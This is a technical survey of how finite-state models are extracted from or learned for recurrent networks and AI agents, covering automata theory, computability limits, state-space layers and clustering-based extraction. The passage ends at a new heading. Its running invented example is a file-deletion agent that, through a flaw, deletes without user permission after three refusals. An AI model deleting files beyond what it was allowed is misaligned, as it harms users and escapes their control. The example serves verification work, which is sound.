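# Extracting and learning finite-state models of recurrent networks and AI agents

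## Hidden state, finite-state models and the two ways to obtain them

A finite-state model describes a system with memory by listing a finite number of states and giving, for every state and every possible input, the system's output and next state. Researchers build such models of recurrent neural networks and AI agents, whose memory is hard to inspect. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a vector of numbers from each element to the next. An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop with a memory and a set of tools. How either system responds to an input depends on the inputs that came before. A finite-state model shows that dependence in a form that people can read and that software can search for unwanted behaviour.

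Neural networks and finite-state machines have a common origin. Jacobsson (2006) points out in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* that McCulloch and Pitts built finite automata out of binary recurrent networks in 1943, in their theoretical work on nervous systems. AI agents came much later, and Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) note in *Automata from Agent Traces* that they now take tens to hundreds of steps per task, and that nobody writes down the underlying state structure.

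### Where the hidden state is

A recurrent network computes its new state from its old state and the current input. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, write this as h(t+1) = g(h(t), x(t+1)), where x is the input vector and h the state vector. A second function, f, maps the state to accept or reject. To process a sequence, the network starts from a fixed initial state and applies g once per symbol. An outside observer sees the input symbols and the network's verdict, but not h. The vector h is the network's hidden state, a term for whatever a system carries from one step to the next that its current input and output do not show. Weiss and colleagues call such a network a "deterministic, though possibly infinite, state machine" because g and f always return the same result for the same arguments, but there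 is no limit to the number of different real-valued state vectors.

An agent has the same form, with more parts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) models it as a policy (the language model), a memory store, a retrieval function and a write function. At each step the agent receives an observation, and the retrieval function fetches relevant material from the store. The language model then picks an action based on the system prompt, the retrieved material and the recent history, and the write function may add the new experience to the store. If the model's weights stay fixed while the loop runs, only the store and the history change. If s denotes both together, the loop is again new s = update(old s, what happened in this step). According to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), the prevailing design keeps s partly in a limited context window and partly in large external databases.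 *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) divides the work between one transformer that decides and another that executes, but its design also has a memory module that holds what the agent wrote at earlier steps.

Agents bring two complications. The language model usually samples its action from a probability distribution, so the same state and observation can produce different actions. Tool use can also have lasting effects. For example, a file the agent edited at step 3 may affect step 30, so whoever builds the finite-state model has to decide whether the file is part of the agent's state or its environment.

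### DFAs, Mealy machines and Markov chains

The simplest commonly used model is the deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which reads a string and accepts or rejects it. A DFA consists of an input alphabet Σ, a finite set of states Q, an initial state q0, a set of accepting states F and a transition function δ: Q × Σ → Q. It starts in q0, applies δ once for each symbol, and accepts if it ends in a state in F.

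A DFA that accepts only the binary strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s needs four states, one for each combination of odd and even counts. Only the state where both counts are even accepts. This language is one of the seven Tomita grammars, which are small languages over 0 and 1. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks on these grammars to test extraction methods, as many researchers had done before them.

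An agent responds at every step, so a model that only accepts or rejects whole strings describes it poorly. A Mealy machine emits an output on every transition. It replaces the accepting states with a finite output alphabet Y and an output function λ: Q × Σ → Y. In the closely related Moore machine, the output depends on the state alone. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) combines λ and the transition function δ into one function that maps a state and an input to an output and a next state. Jacobsson defines the recurrent network and the Mealy machine side by side, with the same six components: inputs, outputs, states, transition function, output function and initial state. The definitions differ only in their sets, which are finite for the Mealy machine and consist of real vectors for the network.

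A Markov chain replaces the transition rules of these machines with probabilities. For every pair of states i and j, it gives the probability P(i, j) that a system in state i goes to j next, and the probabilities out of each state add up to one. The next state depends only on the current one. The usual estimate of P(i, j) is the share of recorded transitions out of i that went to j. Probabilistic models of this general family suit agents that sample their actions. For example, *ATLAS* (2026) applies stochastic automata learning to recorded agent interactions.

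### An agent that deletes files

In an invented example, an agent can delete files but is supposed to do so only with the user's permission. It accepts two inputs, c (the user confirms) and d (a request to delete), and has three outputs, ack, refuse and run. A confirmation permits one deletion and resets the count of refusals to zero. The agent refuses a request without a confirmation and adds one to the count. Because of a flaw in the program, after k = 3 refusals in a row the agent runs the next d anyway and resets the count to zero.

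The program's two variables record whether a confirmation is pending and how many times in a row the agent has refused. Their values could be combined in eight ways, but only five combinations can occur, because a confirmation clears the count and the agent never refuses while a confirmation is pending.

| Internal state (confirmed?, refusals) | On c: output, next state | On d: output, next state |
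|---|---|---|
| (no, 0), the initial state | ack, (yes, 0) | refuse, (no, 1) |
| (no, 1) | ack, (yes, 0) | refuse, (no, 2) |
| (no, 2) | ack, (yes, 0) | refuse, (no, 3) |
| (no, 3) | ack, (yes, 0) | run, (no, 0) |
| (yes, 0) | ack, (yes, 0) | run, (no, 0) |

This table is a Mealy machine with five states. From the initial state, the input sequence dddd produces refuse, refuse, refuse, run, so the agent deletes something that nobody approved. The count is hidden state because an observer who sees only the latest d and the latest refuse cannot tell whether the agent will refuse the next request or carry out the deletion.

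The same agent becomes a Markov chain when its inputs arrive at random. Suppose each input is independently c or d with probability 1/2. Each state then has two transitions of probability 1/2, and in the long run one deletion in sixteen is unconfirmed, because an unconfirmed deletion takes four ds in a row from (no, 0). This fraction depends on the user as well as the agent. If the user never confirms, every deletion is unconfirmed, even though the agent's program is the same.

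### Behavioural states

Two rows of the table, (no, 3) and (yes, 0), are identical. In both states, c gives ack and leads to (yes, 0), and d gives run and leads to (no, 0). Any sequence of inputs therefore produces the same outputs from either state, so the program's five states can be reduced to four without changing its behaviour.

In general, behavioural states are defined in terms of histories, the input sequences so far. Two histories u and v are equivalent if the system responds identically to every continuation w after u and after v. If the system accepts or rejects sequences, uw and vw must get the same verdict for every w, and a w that gets different verdicts is called a distinguishing extension. If the system produces outputs step by step, the outputs must be the same all along w, or have the same probabilities if the agent samples its actions. Each class of equivalent histories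 is one behavioural state.

John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that a DFA can recognise a language exactly when this equivalence has a finite number of classes. The smallest such DFA has one state per class and is unique apart from the names of its states. *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019) notes that the idea extends to Mealy machines.

The deletion agent's four classes are q0 = (no, 0), q1 = (no, 1), q2 = (no, 2), and q3, which joins (no, 3) and (yes, 0). No two can be merged. A single d separates q3 from the rest, since it gives run only from q3. The sequence dd separates q2 from q0 and q1. The sequence ddd separates q0 from q1, since it gives three refusals from q0 but ends with run from q1.

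Merging states that are not equivalent can make a deterministic agent look random. If a model merged (no, 1) and (no, 2), the sequence dd from the merged state would sometimes give two refusals and sometimes a refusal and a deletion. Jacobsson describes this effect for recurrent networks, where one state of the model stands for many state vectors of the network. Discarding the differences between those vectors can make deterministic sequences appear stochastic.

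Even a correct merge loses information. State q3 no longer records whether the user has confirmed, so the four-state machine can't be used to answer questions about the program's variable "confirmed". It can still reveal the flaw if the requirement is stated only in terms of inputs and outputs, for example that every run needs a c since the previous run. The inputs ddd lead to q3 without a c, and the next d produces the output run.

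### Two kinds of access

The definition of behavioural state does not refer to the system's internals. There are therefore two ways to obtain a model of the behaviour, and they differ in the access they need.

Extraction works from the implementation: activations, weights, memory contents or program code. This is easy for the deletion agent. We start at (no, 0), work out from the code what c and d do there, and repeat this for every new state until no new ones appear. This gives the table above, and a standard minimisation step merges the two identical rows. For a recurrent network, the state vectors are real-valued and may rarely repeat, so most methods first group them, often by clustering the activations.

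Automata learning uses only a system's inputs and outputs. *Model-Based Testing IoT Communication via Active Automata Learning* (2019) describes the usual situation as one where the learner knows only the input and output interface of a black-box system. Learning is active when the learner chooses inputs and runs the system on them, as the L* algorithm does, and passive when the learner has only recorded runs. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) likewise distinguishes the two by whether the learner gets feedback from the system.

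Someone who cannot read the deletion agent's code does not know that it has a counter, let alone that the counter stops at three. The machine the designer had in mind has two states, "confirmed" and "not confirmed", and runs a deletion only from "confirmed". It gives the same outputs as the real agent on all fourteen input sequences of length one to three, and on all sixteen sequences of length four except dddd. Recorded runs in which no user insisted that many times would fit the two-state machine perfectly.

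The literature uses the word "extraction" for both routes. Weiss and colleagues use it in their title, though they build their automaton from queries to the network and use the activations only to search for sequences on which the automaton is wrong. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also use it in theirs, *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, though they explicitly treat the network as a black box. They cluster the probabilities it outputs at each step and count the transitions between clusters.

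Cho and colleagues also write that they extract finite-state machines, but they work from recorded agent runs. They map each message to one of a small set of activities, and a state of their machine is the last activity. Such a state need not be a behavioural state. On the deletion agent, every request for deletion would lead to the same state, whether it was the first or the fourth, and from there the model would allow either a refusal or a deletion. The model would not keep the count of requests, so it would miss the rule behind the flaw.

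An older set of labels makes the distinction more carefully. Andrews and colleagues proposed it in 1995 for methods that derive rules from neural networks. Decompositional methods build rules from individual neurons, pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box, and eclectic methods mix the two. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) credits the pedagogical idea to Craven and Shavlik, who in 1994 described rule extraction as learning the function that the network computes. A later label, compositional, covers methods that analyse a whole layer of neurons together. When Jacobsson surveyed the field, all but one of the algorithms for recurrent networks were of this type. Decompositional and compositional methods are extraction in the narrow sense, and pedagogical methods are automata learning when their result is a state machine.

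### Fidelity and accuracy

*Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) defines a finished model's accuracy as its agreement with the true targets of the task, and its fidelity as its agreement with the network's own predictions. The two measures coincide only if the network makes no mistakes.

The designer's two-state machine has perfect accuracy on the deletion task because it never deletes without permission. The real agent does delete without permission, so the machine's fidelity is imperfect. The four-state machine has perfect fidelity because it reproduces this flaw. Predicting what the deployed agent will do requires the four-state machine, although it would score worse on a test of correct behaviour.

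The gap also occurs in trained networks. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses. It correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings, but it also accepted 25.net, which is not an email address. An automaton that is faithful to the network must accept 25.net too, so they measure the accuracy of their automata against the network.

Wang and colleagues instead score each DFA on test strings labelled by the original grammar, and count how often it is identical to the grammar's own DFA. These measures are a reasonable way to find out which kinds of network learn a grammar well, but they give little evidence of whether a DFA describes the network it came from. Jacobsson reports a 1992 result of Giles and colleagues in which the extracted machines sometimes generalised better than the networks themselves. That is a success if the goal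 is to learn the grammar, but the machine misdescribes the network on every string where the machine is right and the network is wrong.

Fidelity also depends on the inputs used in the comparison. The two-state machine matches the deletion agent on every sequence of up to three inputs and on 15 of the 16 sequences of length four. It does not match the agent on any sequence of four or more inputs that are all d.

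## When a system's behaviour is finite-state at all

By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, an exact finite model exists only if the system has a finite number of behavioural states. The deletion agent has four such states. A system whose responses can depend on an unlimited amount of information about its history has infinitely many, so every finite model of it is wrong on some input sequence. Whether a recurrent network has finitely many states depends on its cell type and the precision of the numbers in its state vector. For an agent, it depends on how much memory the agent has and how it can access that memory.

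### Networks with unlimited precision

In 1995 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks can compute anything computable by a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. The networks in their proof have rational weights and an activation function that leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged and clips all others to 0 or 1. According to *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017), one such network with 886 hidden units can simulate any Turing machine, at one machine step per network step.

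The proof stores a whole stack of bits in a single unit. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) explains that the unit's value is a fraction whose base-4 digits are the contents of the stack. The digit 1 stands for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1, so a stack with a 1 on top of a 0 is q = 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To add a bit b, the network replaces q with q/4 + (2b + 1)/4. To read the top bit, it computes 4q − 2 and clips the result, which gives 1 if the top digit is 3 and 0 if it is 1. To remove the top bit, it computes 4q and subtracts the top digit. Two such stacks can hold a Turing machine's tape, one for each side of the machine's current position.

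This construction needs unlimited precision, because every added bit makes the fraction two binary digits longer. It also needs unlimited time, since the network first encodes the whole input in its state and then runs for as long as the Turing machine would. Later constructions are smaller but still need unlimited precision. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (Mali, Kifer and colleagues, 2023) uses 11 neurons in a second-order network, where the weights act on products of state and input values.

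### Finite precision and counting

Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, so any network that runs on one has a finite number of possible state vectors and is strictly a finite-state machine. But there are far too many to list. A small network with 100 units of 32 bits each has 2^3200, or about 10^963. Many may never occur and many may be equivalent, just as the deletion agent's eight combinations reduce to four behavioural states, but we can't tell from the precision alone how many remain.

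A trained network may in practice make only a few distinctions. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, trained networks on about 500 regular languages (languages that a DFA can recognise) and then tried to predict the minimal DFA's state from the network's state vector. The predictions were often poor, and worse for larger DFAs. Merging a few DFA states into "superstates" improved the predictions more than merging states at random did. For any two states of a minimal DFA, some continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other, so a network that gave both the same state vector would get that continuation wrong after one of them. Either the networks had not learned the languages exactly, or the predictors missed differences between the state vectors.

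Types of cell differ mainly in whether they can count. To recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's, for every n, a system must remember how many a's it has seen, which takes a separate behavioural state for each number. An LSTM updates its memory cell by c_new = f·c + i·g, where f and i lie between 0 and 1 and g lies between −1 and 1. With f and i at 1, the cell can go up or down by 1 at each step, with no upper limit. A GRU (gated recurrent unit) instead takes a weighted average of its old state and a new value between −1 and 1, so its state stays in that range. The simple recurrent network, or Elman network, squashes its state into the same range.

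*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) compares LSTMs, GRUs and simple recurrent networks at finite precision, with computation time proportional to input length. Under these conditions, LSTMs can count without limit, while GRUs and simple networks remain finite-state. In training, the LSTMs learned to use particular dimensions as counters, but the GRUs did not. *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages* (2020) accordingly classes the languages of GRUs and simple networks as exactly the regular languages, and places those of LSTMs between two classes of counter-machine languages. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) makes the same distinction.

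These results depend on what "finite precision" means. A ReLU unit sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it can count by adding 1 at each step, which is why the 2018 paper groups ReLU networks with LSTMs. Yet *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (Korsky and Berwick, 2019) proves that finite-precision ReLU networks with one hidden layer are exactly as powerful as DFAs. Both can be right, because a counter with a fixed number of bits eventually stops working. A standard 32-bit floating-point number that goes up by 1 at a time stops increasing at 2^24, about 16.8 million. A deployed LSTM that counts is therefore finite-state too, but its exact DFA could need millions of states for one counter. A smaller DFA can only approximate it, for example by matching it on strings up to some length.

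### Deciding whether a network and an automaton are equivalent

Two weighted automata, or two recurrent networks, are equivalent if they give every string the same weight. A network's weight for a string is the product of the probabilities it gives to each symbol in turn and then to the end of the string. An algorithm can decide whether two deterministic weighted automata are equivalent in time that grows with the cube of their total number of states. Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide equivalence for all pairs of recurrent networks with a single ReLU layer and rational weights of unlimited precision.

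The proof uses the halting problem: no program can decide for every Turing machine whether it ever halts. For any Turing machine M, Chen and colleagues build a network that reads strings of a's and simulates one step of M per a. The network gives probability 1/2 to another a and 1/2 to the end of the string, except at the step where M halts, if it ever does. A second network always gives 1/2 to each. The two networks are equivalent if and only if M never halts, so a program that decided equivalence would also solve the halting problem. For the same reason, no program can find the smallest network equivalent to a given one.

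Marzouk and de la Higuera replace the trivial network with a one-state probabilistic automaton, which shows that equivalence is undecidable even for the smallest possible model. No program can compute a distance between the network and the automaton either, since that distance would be zero exactly when the two were equivalent. Comparing them only on strings up to a given length is still EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time.

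Chen and colleagues do find one case that a program can decide. If a network and a probabilistic automaton are both consistent, meaning that each one's weights for all finite strings add up to one, a program can decide whether any string's two weights differ by more than a threshold c. It checks the strings one by one until it finds such a difference or until the strings checked so far have a total weight of at least 1 − c in both models. At that point, no remaining string can weigh more than c in either model, so its two weights can't differ by more than c. However, Chen and colleagues also prove that no program can decide whether a network is consistent, so the user has to know this from elsewhere.

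At finite precision, a network and a DFA are both finite machines, so comparing them is decidable in principle, but a search may have to go through something like the 10^963 states above. Shortcuts are unlikely to work in every case, because Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that the threshold problem for strings of limited length is NP-hard, even for a network with two hidden units, no memory and two bits per number. They argue that the hardness result extends to LSTMs and GRUs. Their undecidability proof covers only ReLU networks, and the longer *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) leaves LSTMs and GRUs to future work. These are all worst-case results, so a particular trained network may still be easy to compare with a particular automaton.

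### State-space models

Many current language models combine transformer layers with state-space layers, a kind of recurrent layer that computers can process in parallel. A state-space layer updates its state by x_t = A(u_t)·x_(t−1) + B(u_t)·u_t, where u_t is the input and A and B are matrices that may depend on it. It can simulate any DFA if A is unrestricted. Each DFA state gets its own coordinate, and the matrix for an input symbol moves a 1 from the old state's coordinate to the new one's. Multiplying unrestricted matrices takes a lot of computation, so most designs restrict A, often to a diagonal matrix.

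A layer can track parity, meaning whether a string has an odd number of 1s, with a single number that starts at 1 and changes sign at every 1 in the input. The layers in Mamba, a widely used state-space model, can't do this because their diagonal entries are positive. Complex entries can change the sign, but diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, while in many automata the order of the inputs matters. Stacking several complex diagonal layers solves this only for "solvable" automata, whose transitions can be broken down into cyclic counters. The smallest group that isn't solvable is A5, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects.

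Terzić, Menet and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models*, propose a layer, PD-SSM, that can simulate any N-state automaton with N dimensions and about as much computation as a diagonal layer. Its transition matrix A is the product of a diagonal matrix and a matrix with a single 1 in each column. They tested it on four automaton tasks, with training sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and test sequences of 40 to 256. Most of the figures for other models come from earlier work.

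| Model | Accuracy on parity (%) | Average over four tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| PD-SSM | 99.9 | 98.8 |
| Gated DeltaProduct (products of diagonal-plus-low-rank matrices) | 98.8 | 79.5 |
| Complex diagonal | 61.8 | 73.6 |
| Mamba (real diagonal) | 54.5 | 60.8 |
| Transformer | 52.2 | 47.7 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 35.0 |

The complex diagonal model can represent parity but did not learn it. PD-SSM also failed to learn an automaton that it can represent. It scored 100% on A5, but only 1.07% on the 120 permutations of five objects when the input alphabet contained 32 of those permutations.

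A model can fail at parity and still be finite-state. At fixed precision, a Mamba layer is a finite-state machine, but a different one from the two-state parity automaton. A faithful model of the layer would have to reproduce its mistakes on long strings.

### Transformers that write out their reasoning

A transformer can keep track of a state by writing it in its output. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained transformers similar to GPT-2 to read a sequence of elements of a 60-element group and write the running product after each one. An automaton with 60 states, one per element, describes the correct behaviour.

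They found that neurons in the last layers respond to the state that comes next, whichever combination of previous state and input leads there. They could assign 90% of the neurons in one late layer to particular states. They also compared the sets of active neurons for pairs of prompts, dividing the number active for both prompts by the number active for at least one. This ratio was close to 1 for prompts that led to the same state and close to 0 for prompts that led to different states, as expected if each state has its own set of neurons.

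The model writes its state, the running product, in its output at every step, so by this report's definition the product is hardly hidden state. When Zhang and colleagues replaced an earlier written state with a wrong one, the model still predicted the next state almost perfectly. When they replaced the latest one, accuracy fell to 1.7%, but it rose to 89.6% after training on examples with such errors.

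The 60-state automaton also stopped being a good model of this transformer beyond roughly the sequence lengths used in training. The transformer was trained on sequences of up to 20 elements and got 99% of sequences right at length 20, 24% at length 24 and none at length 30, whereas an LSTM stayed at 100%.

### Three kinds of agent memory

*Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies agents by the memory their software framework lets them keep between steps. It describes behaviour as traces, which are sequences of perception-action pairs. Perceptions and actions come from finite alphabets, so someone first has to sort free text and numbers into finitely many symbols. The theorems are about which traces are possible, meaning their probability is above zero.

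Their first theorem shows that if an agent's memory has a fixed maximum size and is fully encoded in a finite set of control states, the agent's possible traces form a regular set. The proof builds a finite automaton with one transition for each step the architecture permits, and assumes that the language model gives every permitted step a nonzero probability. A companion theorem represents the probabilities with a finite Markov chain, or with a Markov decision process if the behaviour of the tools is partly unspecified. A Markov decision process leaves some choices open instead of giving them probabilities.

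The second theorem covers agents that delegate, where a task may start a subtask, which may start another, and each returns to the task that called it. If a stack of unfinished tasks is the only memory that can grow, the possible traces form a context-free set, which a finite automaton with a stack can recognise. A DFA cannot check that every call has a matching return when calls can nest to any depth, because it would need a state for each depth. An algorithm can still determine whether such an agent can reach an unsafe state.

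An agent that can read and write an unlimited store in any order falls under the third theorem. Its possible traces form a recursively enumerable set: a program can list them all, but there may be no program that can decide, for every trace, whether it is possible. Questions such as whether the agent can ever reach an unsafe state are therefore undecidable in general. Koohestani and colleagues also state the converse, that every recursively enumerable set of traces belongs to some agent. The converse holds only if traces must be completed runs. Otherwise every beginning of a possible trace is also a possible trace, and not every recursively enumerable set has this property.

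The same product can fall into different classes depending on its settings. An agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls is in the first class if it rereads only a fixed window of its history, and in the third if it can reread an unlimited store. Several agents with bounded memory still form a finite-state system, though ten agents with four states each have 4^10 joint states, about a million. If the agents share an unlimited store, the system is in the third class.

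### Abstractions that are exact for control

The first theorem requires the abstraction, which maps the agent's full configurations to a finite set of abstract states, to be "exact for control". This means that, for every perception, two configurations with the same abstract state must permit the same pairs of action and next abstract state.

Merging (no, 3) and (yes, 0) in the deletion agent passes this test, because their rows in the agent's table are identical. The designer's division into "confirmed" and "not confirmed" fails, because on d the agent refuses in (no, 0) but deletes in (no, 3). Merging only (no, 1) and (no, 2) also fails. The agent refuses on d in both states, but from (no, 1) it stays in the merged state, while from (no, 2) it moves to (no, 3).

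If an abstraction fails the test, the automaton built from it still contains every real trace but may also contain impossible ones. With the designer's two states, for example, it would allow a deletion at the first d. So if a check finds no unsafe trace in the automaton, that result also holds for the real system, but an unsafe trace it finds may be a false alarm.

No finite abstraction is exact for an agent that keeps a to-do list in a notes file of unlimited size. On input p, the agent adds a task and replies "noted". On input x, it does a task and removes it from the file, or replies "none" if there are no tasks left. Because the list can grow without limit, any finite abstraction must give the same abstract state to lists of i and j tasks, for some i < j. If the abstraction were exact, the two lists would still share an abstract state after i inputs of x, when they hold 0 and j − i tasks.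 But on the next x, the agent replies "none" in the first case and does a task in the second.

If all tasks are alike, a stack is enough to count the pending ones, and the traces are context-free. If there are two kinds of task and the agent does the oldest first, a stack is not enough, because it returns the newest task first. Limiting the agent to K pending tasks would make it finite-state again, with K + 1 states if the tasks are alike.

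Passing the test does not guarantee a useful model. Suppose a language model chooses whether to refuse or carry out each deletion request, and the framework always permits both. An abstraction with a single state is exact for control, but the automaton only shows that any request may lead to a deletion. The abstraction can also get the probabilities wrong, because configurations that permit the same actions may give them different probabilities. A Markov chain is exact only if the merged configurations also have the same probabilities for every next abstract state and action.

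### Does a bounded context window make an agent finite-state?

An agent whose only memory is a context window of limited length has a finite number of possible states. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^500,000 full windows. As long as the agent only adds text, no window occurs twice in a run, so a model with one state per window would be little more than a list of the recorded runs. An agent with an external database is formally finite-state only if the database also has a size limit.

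A small finite model is useful if most differences between context windows have no effect on the agent's behaviour, or if an abstraction keeps the differences that matter for the question being asked. This is hard to confirm for a language model. In a real deletion agent, the count might exist only as the number of refusals in the context window, not as a program variable, and the language model might become more likely to delete as refusals add up. Koohestani and colleagues list this as a limitation of their theory, because the prompt works as an additional memory and their finite-state result holds only if nothing outside the intended memory affects the agent's decisions.

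The rules that an agent's framework enforces hold whatever is in the context window. Koohestani and colleagues describe a flight-booking agent with control states for getting the destination, date and budget, confirming, and booking. If the framework blocks the booking tool until the user has confirmed, the agent cannot book before then. But the probability that it books the wrong flight depends on the context, so a Markov chain over those few control states can only give an average over the conversations used to estimate the chain.

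## Extracting a machine from internal activations

A trained recurrent network has no named variables like those in the deletion agent's code, and its state vectors rarely repeat exactly. Extracting a machine therefore requires deciding which vectors count as the same state, and most of the research since the early 1990s is about that decision.

### The classic procedure

The extractor runs a trained network on a set of strings and records the network's state vector before and after each symbol. A string of ten symbols gives eleven vectors, including the initial one, and ten transitions.

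The next step is to divide the space of vectors into a finite number of regions, each becoming a state of the machine. Giles and colleagues (1992) and Omlin and Giles (1996) used a grid, cutting the range of each hidden unit into equal bins. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two bins per unit and a threshold of 0.5, where the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) falls into the region (1, 0, 0). The drawback is that N units with q bins per unit make q^N regions, or about 10^30 for 100 units with two bins each.

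Clustering avoids this because the number of regions no longer depends on the number of units. In k-means, the user chooses k, and the algorithm places k centres in the space. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. A self-organising map, which Tiňo and Šajda used in 1995, also has centres but links them in a fixed layout. When one centre moves towards a vector, its neighbours in the layout move too, so neighbouring centres end up representing similar vectors.

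The next step is to find the transitions between regions. One method is a breadth-first search, the same search that lists the deletion agent's states, applied to regions instead of program states. This gives fairly consistent tables but takes a lot of computation when the alphabet is large. Counting the recorded transitions takes less computation, but these can conflict, since the same symbol may lead from one region to different regions on different occasions. Such a conflict means the region contains vectors that the network treats differently. Wang and colleagues keep the most frequent transition and discard the others. A majority vote can also decide whether a region accepts or rejects.

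Finally, a standard algorithm minimises the machine. It first puts all accepting states in one group and all rejecting states in another. Whenever a symbol takes some members of a group into one group and other members into a different one, the algorithm splits the group. When no more splits are possible, each group becomes one state. Minimisation removes duplicate states without changing what the machine accepts, but it can't restore a distinction that the clustering has lost.

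### The deletion agent with two, four and five clusters

Suppose a small network imitates the deletion agent exactly, and its state vector has two numbers. The first is 1 if a confirmation is pending and 0 otherwise. The second is the number of refusals divided by 3. Only five vectors occur. If the inputs are c or d with probability 1/2 each, the vectors make up these shares of a long record:

| Vector | State of the program | Share of the record |
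|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (no, 0) | 8/30 |
| (0, 1/3) | (no, 1) | 4/30 |
| (0, 2/3) | (no, 2) | 2/30 |
| (0, 1) | (no, 3) | 1/30 |
| (1, 0) | (yes, 0) | 15/30 |

With k = 2, the best k-means clustering puts (1, 0) in one cluster and the other four vectors in the second. This partition doesn't track the number of refusals. In the second cluster, the agent responds to d by refusing fourteen times out of fifteen and deleting once. The majority vote discards the deletion, so the extracted machine is the designer's two-state machine, which has no flaw.

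K-means with four clusters does not recover the agent's four behavioural states. The two vectors that behave identically, (0, 1) and (1, 0), are the farthest apart. K-means minimises the squared distances between vectors and their centres, so it instead merges (0, 2/3) and (0, 1), which are close together and rare. From this cluster, d leads to a refusal twice as often as to a deletion, so the majority vote makes the machine refuse and stay where it is. The machine then refuses every unconfirmed request, and minimisation reduces it to the designer's two states again.

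With k = 5, every vector has its own cluster and there are no conflicts. The machine has the same five states as the program, and minimisation merges (0, 1) with (1, 0), which leaves the correct four. It is therefore safer to choose k well above the expected number of states and let minimisation remove the surplus. Checking the transitions that the majority vote discards also helps, because with two or four clusters they include the flaw.

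### The Tomita languages

Most extraction experiments use the seven languages that Tomita proposed in 1982. Their correct DFAs are known and small, so researchers can check an extracted machine state by state. The state counts below include any state from which the DFA can no longer accept.

| Language | Accepted strings | States in the minimal DFA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | repetitions of 10 | 3 |
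| 3 | an odd run of 1s is always followed by an even run of 0s | 5 |
| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any of the four runs may be empty | 5 |

Wang and colleagues, in their comparison of network types, sort these languages by how the number of accepted strings grows with string length. In languages 1, 2 and 7 it grows only polynomially, so almost all long strings are rejected. In languages 3 and 4 it grows exponentially, but more slowly than the number of all strings. In languages 5 and 6 the accepted strings remain a fixed share of the total, except at some lengths where language 5 has none. Changing any one symbol in a string of even length changes whether language 5 accepts it, so a network can't ignore any symbol.

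An extracted machine can be highly accurate without being correct. For language 2, a machine that rejects every string is almost perfect on long random strings. Wang and colleagues found that machines extracted from one type of simple recurrent network were close to 100% accurate on this language, although only about 10% of them were correct DFAs.

### Second-order networks and other types

The 2017 experiment used second-order networks with sigmoid units. Each input symbol in such a network in effect selects its own weight matrix, which suits DFA transitions. Mali and colleagues prove that a second-order network can simulate an n-state DFA with only n + 1 units.

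Wang and colleagues trained ten such networks for each Tomita language, each with a different random initial state vector, on strings of up to 15 symbols. They ran the classic procedure on every network with k from 3 to 15, which makes 130 extractions per language. The extracted machines had perfect test accuracy in 100% of cases for language 1, 50% for language 3, and 75% on average over all languages. Many failures occurred at values of k that were too small. The networks also learned the minimum length of the training strings, which was three symbols. The machines extracted for language 3 needed an extra state to reproduce this minimum, so they had six states instead of five.

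The extracted machine was sometimes much more accurate than its network. After ten rounds of training on language 3, a network classified 99% of the short test strings correctly but only 9% of the 200-symbol strings. The DFA extracted from it classified all the long strings correctly. Wang and colleagues see extraction as a way to handle long sequences, but the DFA agreed with the network on only 9% of those strings.

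Wang and colleagues later compared simple recurrent networks, second-order networks, LSTMs, GRUs and MI-RNNs, which approximate second-order multiplication with fewer weights. For each language, all the networks had about the same number of parameters and reached 100% accuracy on the training set. On languages 5 and 6, only second-order networks and MI-RNNs yielded any correct DFAs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the state vectors of LSTMs and GRUs may not form separate groups, and that the networks' gates distinguish the states in some other way.

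Wang and colleagues' failures may owe as much to the training as to the cell type. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, obtained correct DFAs for languages 5 and 6 from simple recurrent networks, even with ordinary k-means. They used 20 clusters and trained their networks on 100,000 strings of 100 symbols, giving the correct verdict after every symbol. For these two languages, Wang and colleagues used at most 15 clusters and trained on strings of at most 12 symbols, giving one verdict per string.

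### Merging the nodes of a prefix tree

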